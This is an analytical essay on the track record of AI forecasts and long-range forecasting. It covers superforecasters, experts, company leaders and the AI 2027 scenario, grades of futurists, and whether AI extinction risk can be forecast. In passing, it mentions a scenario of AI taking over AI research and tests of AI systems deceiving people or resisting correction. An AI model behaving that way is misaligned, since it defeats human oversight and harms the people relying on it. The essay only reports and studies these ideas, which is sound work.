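| AI solves, or substantially assists in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | First solution in September 2026, with the prize still to be decided |

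The FrontierMath forecast was the clearest miss. The best score was 19% when the panel answered, and only 23% of the experts expected it to reach at least 90% by the end of 2030. It reached that level more than four years before the deadline. The median member of the public had expected 50% by 2030, so the experts were closer.

The programming result looks almost as bad, since AI reached the expected score for 2030 within weeks. But the relevant set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A score of 14% means about two problems, and 33% means five. Before the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. With so few problems, luck alone could move a model's score by ten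 percentage points or more. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, presumably for another set of problems, so the forecast was probably still too low, though this comparison can't show how many years off it was.

While the survey was still open, AI could already complete software tasks nearly as long as the panel forecast for December. Todd had forecast 6 hours by December and still thought in October that this was on track.

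OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Low forecasts for 2027 will probably still score well because of the Clay institute's waiting period, as Mayland expected. Some panellists gave that as their reason, and they deserve credit for reading the rules. Others gave a reason that was wrong, even if their forecasts score well. They wrote that current AI lacked the creativity for such problems, and one mathematician on the panel thought that AI could find only new results that leading mathematicians would consider very easy.

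Many of the more optimistic panellists had relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. Sceptics mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. The first solution came 20 months after his remark, although from a rival company. Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but he also had information that the panel lacked.

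These surprises provide almost no evidence about which group to trust, because both groups had given nearly the same answers about the Millennium Prize problems and the length of software tasks. When the groups disagreed on LEAP's questions, the experts usually expected slightly more progress. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), superforecasters expected drugs that AI had helped to discover to make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

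### Forecasters who expected fast progress

If the panel did badly only because it expected too little progress, people who expect a lot should have done better. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI's progress in 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the results. About three-quarters of the forecasters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

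| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
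| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, especially the first two, but the starting values exaggerate how much improvement people had to predict. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI published results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%. People who knew about these results had much less improvement left to predict. Some who didn't were still working from the old scores, which makes it odder that the median SWE-bench forecast was too high.

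Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual total.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts of several hundred well-informed people therefore scored slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have (the three probabilities multiply to 0.117, compared with 0.125), though three questions can't show much.

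Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but were no more accurate. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. In January 2026 she made predictions for the coming year, but by February she thought those about software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

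The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group, the AI Futures Project. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. For instance, SWE-bench scores were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

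The grade depends a good deal on how the group calculates it. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group combined predictions by category to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 104% as fast as one version of the group's forecast predicted and 66% as fast as another version predicted, but the second version contained a graphing error.

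When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise later in 2026, it put the pace at 70% to 90%. Its largest error was on public concern over AI, which had barely changed in the survey it used. It had also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by midyear, but saw no sign that this had happened. In September, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion, according to Todd, while the scenario had projected $38 billion for its largest company.

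This is a good record so far for a story that many readers considered wild. But the group graded its own work, and the grades cover only the early part, in which AI companies grow and their products improve. The dramatic events are set in 2027 and can't be graded yet. Not everyone in the group expects them that soon. The scenario described what they thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later.

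### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Todd compared the main groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it. He suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it to take six to 18 months.

 

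That ranking of superforecasters below experts rests on small differences, and the two groups were practically tied on several of LEAP's questions. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare after seeing the results, and he has a position to defend, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he is candid about his own mistakes. When he scored five of his own LEAP forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two had predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had given only a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027.

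The company leaders' record looks worse on a list of their boldest claims. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as a hit, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. But the site collects the boldest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than a leader's ordinary ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, while Todd would call it nearly right.

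Several of the leaders' larger predictions have not yet resolved. Tetlock and Karger quote Amodei as saying in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expects the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

So far events have favoured the experts on this subject. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Hanania distinguishes predicting that AI will improve very fast from predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction has clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Revenue is a partial exception, since customers are paying for AI far sooner than nearly everyone expected. The share of work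 tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 was also somewhat higher than most of LEAP's forecasters had predicted, at 5.7% instead of 4%.

### Why forecasts of AI's abilities were too low

Todd blames his errors mainly on caution about a fast trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Forecasting between the two is usually a good habit, and superforecasters have had years of practice at it, but this time the faster pace continued.

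He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. A rise from 10% to 12% increases those odds by less than a quarter.

The best score on FrontierMath, for example, rose from 19% in the summer of 2025 to 40% at the end of the year, nearly tripling the odds of a correct answer in about six months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would pass 75% around September 2026, but the median expert had forecast 2030. The panel couldn't have known the December figure, and earlier scores gave little sign of a steady climb, since OpenAI had already reported 24% for o3 in December 2024. By the new year, though, anyone could have worked out that the forecast needed changing.

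Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation. LEAP's surveys have five or six questions, so the median expert spent about eight minutes on each and the median superforecaster about 16. Neither is long for a question about 2040, but the superforecasters spent twice as much time and reached much the same answers. Tetlock and Karger also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

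A lack of technical knowledge also mattered less than one might expect. It may explain why the XPT's superforecasters trailed its AI experts in 2022, but in LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made similar forecasts. Technical experts did no better in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium Prize-type problem. AI did so 21 months later. Changes in wording have moved that survey's answers by decades, so the exact year means little, but no plausible change in wording would have moved the median from 2054 to 2026.

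Company leaders may have done better because they saw new models early. Or they may have predicted fast progress regardless of what they saw, because they needed investors, and progress happened to be fast. These explanations are hard to separate using the public record. Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize problems favours early access as the explanation, while Musk's record favours the need for investors.

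Many of the apparently separate errors may be one error counted repeatedly, because the same improvements in language models raised scores in mathematics, programming and science. But forecasters kept making that error after they had seen it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

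Part of the pattern may come from how people choose which forecasts to score. Suppose researchers give each of ten milestones a median date of 2045 and a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and these probabilities are exactly right. After two years, one milestone will have arrived on average. Commentators will then point out that the researchers' date for it was 18 years too late, and ignore the nine forecasts that are still open. Similarly, a forecast of a quantity for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030.

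This affects the FrontierMath forecast, the LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 and the researchers' date of 2054. It matters much less for questions with a fixed date that has passed, such as the XPT's benchmark questions. Both groups underestimated progress on those. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was far too low on Cybench, somewhat too low on OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench and almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks.

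## Whether accuracy over months predicts accuracy over decades

Superforecasters have no track record on questions about 2100. Anyone who trusts their answers has to assume that they have a general forecasting skill and that it extends to decades and to AI. The evidence for a general skill at short range is fairly good, because people in the Good Judgment Project who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. But most of the project's forecasts were about events only one to six months away, as Luke Muehlhauser points out in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, when 2100 was 78 years away, more than 150 times as long as six months.

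Muehlhauser found one encouraging sign in an unpublished report on the project's fourth year. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters predicted outcomes no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate then as 125 days before closing. He thought this was compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods.

Those data cover only eight months, however, and the superforecasters' accuracy may have held steady because they relied on base rates until late news arrived. If so, they might stay accurate for many years on subjects with stable base rates, but relying on base rates would help much less in forecasting extinction caused by AI, which has none.

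### Forecasts scored after 25 years

In 2015 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. He already had some older forecasts that could test this, but nobody could score them all until 2022.

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters similar questions, along with 40 about secession and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues explain that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance of being right. Four of the 1988 forecasters were specialists who had studied nuclear weapons professionally. In 1997 there were 11 specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The rest were well-educated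 generalists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero.

The table gives average Brier scores. The "actual rate" rule assigns every country the share of changes that happened over the period, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

| Subject | Forecaster or rule | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
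|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | Actual rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| | Actual rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists outperformed the generalists over 25 years, giving an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, compared with the generalists' 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan carried out tests the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The specialists had no advantage over the generalists on questions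 about borders.

Errors grew with time on both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But the questions also became harder, because more countries had time to change, so comparing the forecasters' errors with those of the actual-rate rule is a fairer measure. By that measure, a good deal of the skill on nuclear weapons lasted for 25 years, but most of the skill on borders disappeared. The nuclear specialists' error was smaller than the rule's by about two-thirds at 10 years and by half at 25. On borders, both groups' errors were smaller by about a third at 5 and 10 years, but by only about a tenth at 25. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

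The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only three countries changed status, which produced five positive answers because Tetlock had asked about two of them in both years. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so there were arguably only two separate surprises. The forecasts were also cumulative, so someone who foresaw Pakistan's tests one year ahead also got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only one of the five positive answers, to the 1988 question about North Korea, involved a change more than ten years after the forecast. The evidence that specialists could spot a new nuclear power more than a decade ahead therefore comes from one country and, at most, four specialists.

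Specialists also did better on the countries that never built a bomb, and this advantage did last 25 years. To check whether it came from easy cases such as Sweden, Tetlock and colleagues counted only the more worrying countries, and the specialists still led. Treating Iran as if it had acquired the bomb made the specialists' lead slightly larger.

This study is hard to use in support of superforecasters, because nobody had chosen the generalists for their accuracy and the people who stayed ahead for 25 years were domain experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped more with forecasting nuclear weapons than borders because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has fewer reliable principles for predicting borders. Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on both kinds of knowledge, since what AI will be able to do is partly an engineering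 question, but whether governments and companies will control it is more like a political question.

Forecasts over decades also require a skill that short questions barely test. If an event has a constant 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years gave probabilities for 10 and 25 years that were too low by this formula. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. A superforecaster could have an excellent record on six-month questions without ever doing this calculation. For AI, the formula is only a starting point, because the risk probably won't stay constant.

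In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Group | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But both groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group did better hardly changes the estimate for 2097. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on these questions compared with 0.73 for the others.

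Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trend in accuracy beyond 25 years. They projected that nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always answers 50% at 100 years, while both groups' forecasts of borders would be no better than that after about 50 years. Always answering 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Someone who gave every country no chance of going nuclear would also have beaten it easily over 25 years.

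### Why old predictions are hard to grade

A study designed in advance takes decades, so Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts that other people had already made. He found that most arguments about long-range forecasting relied on anecdotes. Believers listed predictions that now look brilliant, and skeptics listed famous failures. Neither list is a fair sample, because people remember predictions for being strikingly right or wrong.

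Larger collections had other problems. Some forecasts were too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", a description that a chess computer may or may not meet. A forecast from 1967 gave a precise figure for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed about the true number. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which matter because getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50% sure of each but a terrible one for someone who was 95% sure.

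A high success rate can mean little if the predictions were easy, and most collections included no simple rule or public poll to compare them with. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since often nobody had planned to check their answers.

Open Philanthropy tried to improve on this evidence. Muehlhauser contacted Fye and colleagues, who had published a large review of old technology forecasts in 2013, because they had been unusually open about their methods. He then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts.

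A forecast from 1972 in the collection shows how much such a choice can matter. It predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would be at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. But the level didn't reach 380 until about 2005, so a grader who looks only at timing would call the forecast five years early. Muehlhauser also found the comparisons with random guessing in both studies unconvincing, and advised against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up.

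### Why graders reach different verdicts

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright graded one of the best-known collections of predictions in 2002. He asked eight experts to judge 100 predictions from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu graded predictions by people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

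In 2022, Arb Research, the consultancy that reviewed the studies of forecasters and experts, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, requested the grading because he wanted to look at forecasters who were famous for reasons other than the accuracy of their predictions. His *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) discusses the results and several earlier gradings.

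| Forecaster | Graded by | Years ahead | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | Albright's panel | About 33 | 45% |
| Asimov | Arb | 30 or more | 44% |
| Clarke | Arb | 30 or more | 47% |
| Heinlein | Arb | 30 or more | 32% |
| Ray Kurzweil, for 2009 | A 2013 project | 10 | About half |
| Ray Kurzweil, for 2019 | A 2020 follow-up | 20 | About a quarter |
| Ray Kurzweil, from a list on Wikipedia | Luu | Various | 7% |
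| Michio Kaku | Luu | Various | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | Luu | Various | 10% |

The record of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about technology, shows how much a forecaster's measured accuracy depends on who grades it. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, but Luu checked the list behind that claim and found that only 7% of the predictions had come true as written. *Assessing Kurzweil* is more favorable, and argues that even 30% would be much better than chance because the predictions weren't simple yes-or-no questions. That is fair, since someone who names a particular invention and year could be wrong in hundreds of ways. But without knowing how often an ordinary person would have been right, we can't tell how much credit to give him.

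Graders can also agree on the number of correct predictions and disagree about what it means. Muehlhauser thought that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident, because he understood them to be 90% to 95% sure of their predictions. If they had given 90% to each and 45% came true, their Brier score would be

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45,

far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Karnofsky separates overconfidence from ignorance. He thinks that getting 40% to 50% of interesting predictions right can be useful, even if the forecasters were much too sure of them. A reader who knew about the overconfidence could lower every forecast to 45%, but the Brier score would then still be only about 0.248. To show that Kahn and Wiener knew anything useful, a grader would have to compare their predictions with others that were just as specific and came from people without their knowledge.

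Arb tried to address this problem by rating how difficult each prediction had been at the time. Among the difficult ones that it could clearly grade, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

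Karnofsky concluded that Asimov's record looked impressive, Clarke's was solid and Heinlein's was bad. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, similarly judged the three together to be not great, but not terrible.

These grades depend heavily on judgement. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the author's average time horizon. The percentages also leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting those as wrong would reduce Asimov's score from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%. The graders knew what had happened when they rated difficulty, so some correct predictions may have looked easier than they were. Karnofsky also has a stake in the result, because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a poor record for futurists would count against such arguments. He acknowledges that there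 is no clear benchmark, and he published examples so that readers could judge for themselves.

Luu gave low scores partly because he graded more strictly and partly because many of the people he graded applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they didn't know well. He then looked at people he remembered as having been right. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, made nine predictions, mostly about the next 5 to 10 years, and got about half right. Luu also thought that Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had foreseen the internet's importance with uncanny accuracy. He attributes their success to deep knowledge of their field.

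That would favor domain experts, but Luu admits that choosing people for their successes makes the explanation hard to test. He also mentions that Steve Ballmer, whose information was as good as that of Microsoft's earlier leaders, said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

These gradings can't show whether accuracy over months predicts accuracy over decades, because nobody had scored the same people on short-range questions. They do give good reason to think that some people can foresee some things 30 years ahead. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, reports promising early work on automating Arb's method. Automation would let researchers grade many more people, but it couldn't recover probabilities that forecasters never gave.

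### Whether the skill extends to AI

Early predictions about AI give little reason to trust experts on its long-range future. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates were similar to those given by non-experts and to those in earlier predictions that had already failed. The predictions most often put the date 15 to 25 years ahead.

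If people give the same answer in every decade, their answer contains almost no information about the date. Many AI experts therefore seem to have been speculating without good grounds on this question. But they were not practised forecasters giving careful probabilities, so their failure doesn't show that superforecasters would fail too.

Practised forecasters have done better on nearer questions about AI, though not by a wide margin. Metaculus reviewed its resolved yes-or-no questions on the subject and reported a Brier score of 0.207, the same score someone would get by giving 54.5% to the correct answer every time. Metaculus objects to calling this near chance and points out that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. So some forecasting skill probably extends to AI. Given the two groups' scores so far, it is much less clear that superforecasters have an advantage over AI experts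 on these questions.

### Short-range accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100

After scoring the first 38 questions in the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the distant future. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't yet use the scores to choose between the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI.

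*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts resemble opinion polls more than predictions. That may be right, and if so, we should expect correlations close to zero. But they could be close to zero even if short-range skill did carry over.

The institute could compare people's short-range accuracy only with their beliefs about 2100, not with whether those beliefs were right. That correlation can be zero even if short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 1%, and the most accurate short-range forecasters all say about 1%, while half of the less accurate forecasters say 0.1% and half say 10%. Both groups then have about the same average estimate on a logarithmic scale, so accuracy doesn't correlate with higher or lower estimates. The accurate forecasters' estimates would be closer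 together, which could be a sign of skill, but they could also agree because they had learned the same habits.

Noise in the scores also pushes the correlation towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the correlation between two such sets of scores for the same people. If the XPT's scores were as reliable as the Good Judgment Project's (0.65 from one year to the next), a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.24. If their reliability were only 0.2, it would appear as about 0.13. With 169 participants, luck alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would probably have noticed a correlation of 0.24 but could easily have missed one of 0.13. The reliability of the XPT's scores was probably below 0.65, because fewer than 40 questions had resolved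 and many of them depended on the same trends.

Combining subjects may also have hidden differences between the groups. The experts did better on the four AI results and the superforecasters did better on climate technology, but these differences can offset each other in a single score for all 38 questions.

Scoring only the AI questions would avoid this, but four related results can't measure anyone's skill very well. A clear correlation between those scores and estimates of catastrophe would also be hard to interpret. Someone who in 2022 expected rapid AI progress would have scored well on all four questions and probably also given a high estimate of catastrophe. That belief would produce a correlation whether or not the people who held it were good at forecasting.

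The questions due in 2030 will allow a more direct test. The institute plans to compare accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the ones that have already resolved. This should show whether the people who did best over two or three years also did best over eight.

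## The argument that skill at forecasting unprecedented events cannot be measured

Even a clear result in 2030 might not help much in judging forecasts of extinction. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that nobody can measure skill at making such forecasts. They concluded that governments shouldn't base policy on these forecasts, whether they come from superforecasters or AI experts.

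### The argument and its limits

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. They can count similar past cases, as car insurers do. They can deduce the number from a model, as Sherlock Holmes does when he works out that a suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel and puts the chance of catching him at two-thirds. Or they can ask people to trust their judgement because of their track record.

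Estimates of the danger from asteroids combine past cases with a model. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. AI has no past extinctions to count and no comparable model, so forecasters have only their records to offer. Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons why a record isn't enough:

- It counts only for events similar to those the forecaster has already predicted, and extinction caused by AI is unlike all of them.
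- Scores barely change when a forecaster greatly overestimates the chance of tail events.
- The outcome comes too late to help anyone choose a forecaster, and after an extinction nobody would be left to keep score.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record wouldn't persuade anyone to take the alien forecast seriously. They think the XPT's participants were in much the same position. Participants' written reasons looked to them like ordinary speculation, and the answers varied widely even within a group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

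Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to these forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them. They also accept that people can score forecasts of AI milestones, and that someone who has predicted milestones well will probably do so again. But they worry that the milestones easiest to score may matter least. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

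### Whether a single event can have a probability

Other critics deny that a one-off event can have a meaningful probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes for this old view. Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold it, and largely agree with Scott Alexander, who defends such probabilities in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

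Alexander compares a fair coin, a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process with two possible results that a stranger has labelled heads and tails. The best probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, though we know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the unknown process. He concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and is not meant to describe how much someone knows, which people can ask about separately.

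Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) argues that nuclear war was surely more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just after it, when the two sides had set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Anyone who agrees has accepted that some probabilities for a unique event are better than others. But judging which of two moments was more dangerous is much easier than estimating the probability of war at either.

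The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises the harder objection that there is no set of comparable forecasts against which to check a forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same. A single outcome can't show that a 30% chance of extinction was wrong, because both survival and extinction are compatible with it. The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, but weather forecasters can still show over many days that they are well calibrated. The institute accepts this, and also accepts that superforecasters can be well calibrated on wars and elections.

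Replacing the numbers with words wouldn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who writes "unlikely" is making much the same guess in a form that is harder to check. Words also lose information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of likelihood, which made them consistently less accurate. These were ordinary geopolitical questions, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.4% risk of extinction from a 3% one.

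A single probability can nevertheless leave out how much evidence an expert has, which a policymaker needs to know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts to divide 100% between their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. One expert might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Each is three times as certain of safety as of catastrophe, so both could give a probability of 25%, even though the first has strong evidence against a catastrophe and the second has almost no evidence about it. Lohn's method shows this difference, but experts would still have to judge their own ignorance, and those judgments would also be hard to score.

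### What a record on other questions is worth

Tetlock has often heard that geopolitical events are unique and so can't have probabilities. In a 2019 80,000 Hours interview, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he said researchers can test this by putting all the "allegedly unique events" into one set and seeing whether anyone forecasts them well. His tournaments had covered hundreds of these events, and the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated on them year after year.

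He explains the success by saying that an event can be unique in one respect and familiar in others. No country had left the euro by 2015, so a Greek exit looked unprecedented. But it would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, and a forced change of currency, and there are past cases of all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and accept that it works for geopolitics. They reply that extinction caused by AI is much less like anything in the past. People have proposed reference classes for it, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

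Tetlock's test refutes the claim that nobody can forecast events that look unique, but it is weaker evidence about the most unusual ones. If five of a tournament's 500 questions were unlike anything before, forecasters could fail completely on those five and still look well calibrated overall. To detect this, the organisers would have to identify the most unusual questions in advance and score them separately.

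But Narayanan and Kapoor also write that similarity is a matter of degree. If so, a forecaster's record on related questions should be some evidence of skill, and the dispute is over how much. Some defenders of these forecasts reply that people already hold competing views of AI, for instance that it is like search engines or like nuclear weapons, and that these views lead to different predictions about the next few years. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably has the wrong view, which is a reason to trust their long-range forecasts less.

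This seems right but incomplete, and Narayanan and Kapoor have to accept part of it because of what they concede about milestones. But people can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how dangerous it will be. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the sceptics expected more of AI in mathematics than the concerned group did, but were far less worried about its dangers.

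A forecast of extinction can be split into the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance that it then kills everyone. Forecasting records on AI milestones bear mostly on the first. When the XPT groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 still differed sixfold, so agreeing on when AGI will arrive would not resolve their disagreement about what happens next. Tests of how often AI systems deceive people or resist correction provide some evidence about the second chance. The Cosmos Institute accepts that researchers can test claims about such behavior, but points out that no model connects the results to a probability of extinction.

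### How many questions would expose an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no scoring rule penalises overestimates of rare dangers enough for anyone to notice. The claim is mathematical, so it can be checked. Suppose forecaster A gives human extinction from AI a 1% chance and forecaster B gives it one in a million. A might overestimate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have the better record because of slightly better forecasts of everyday events.

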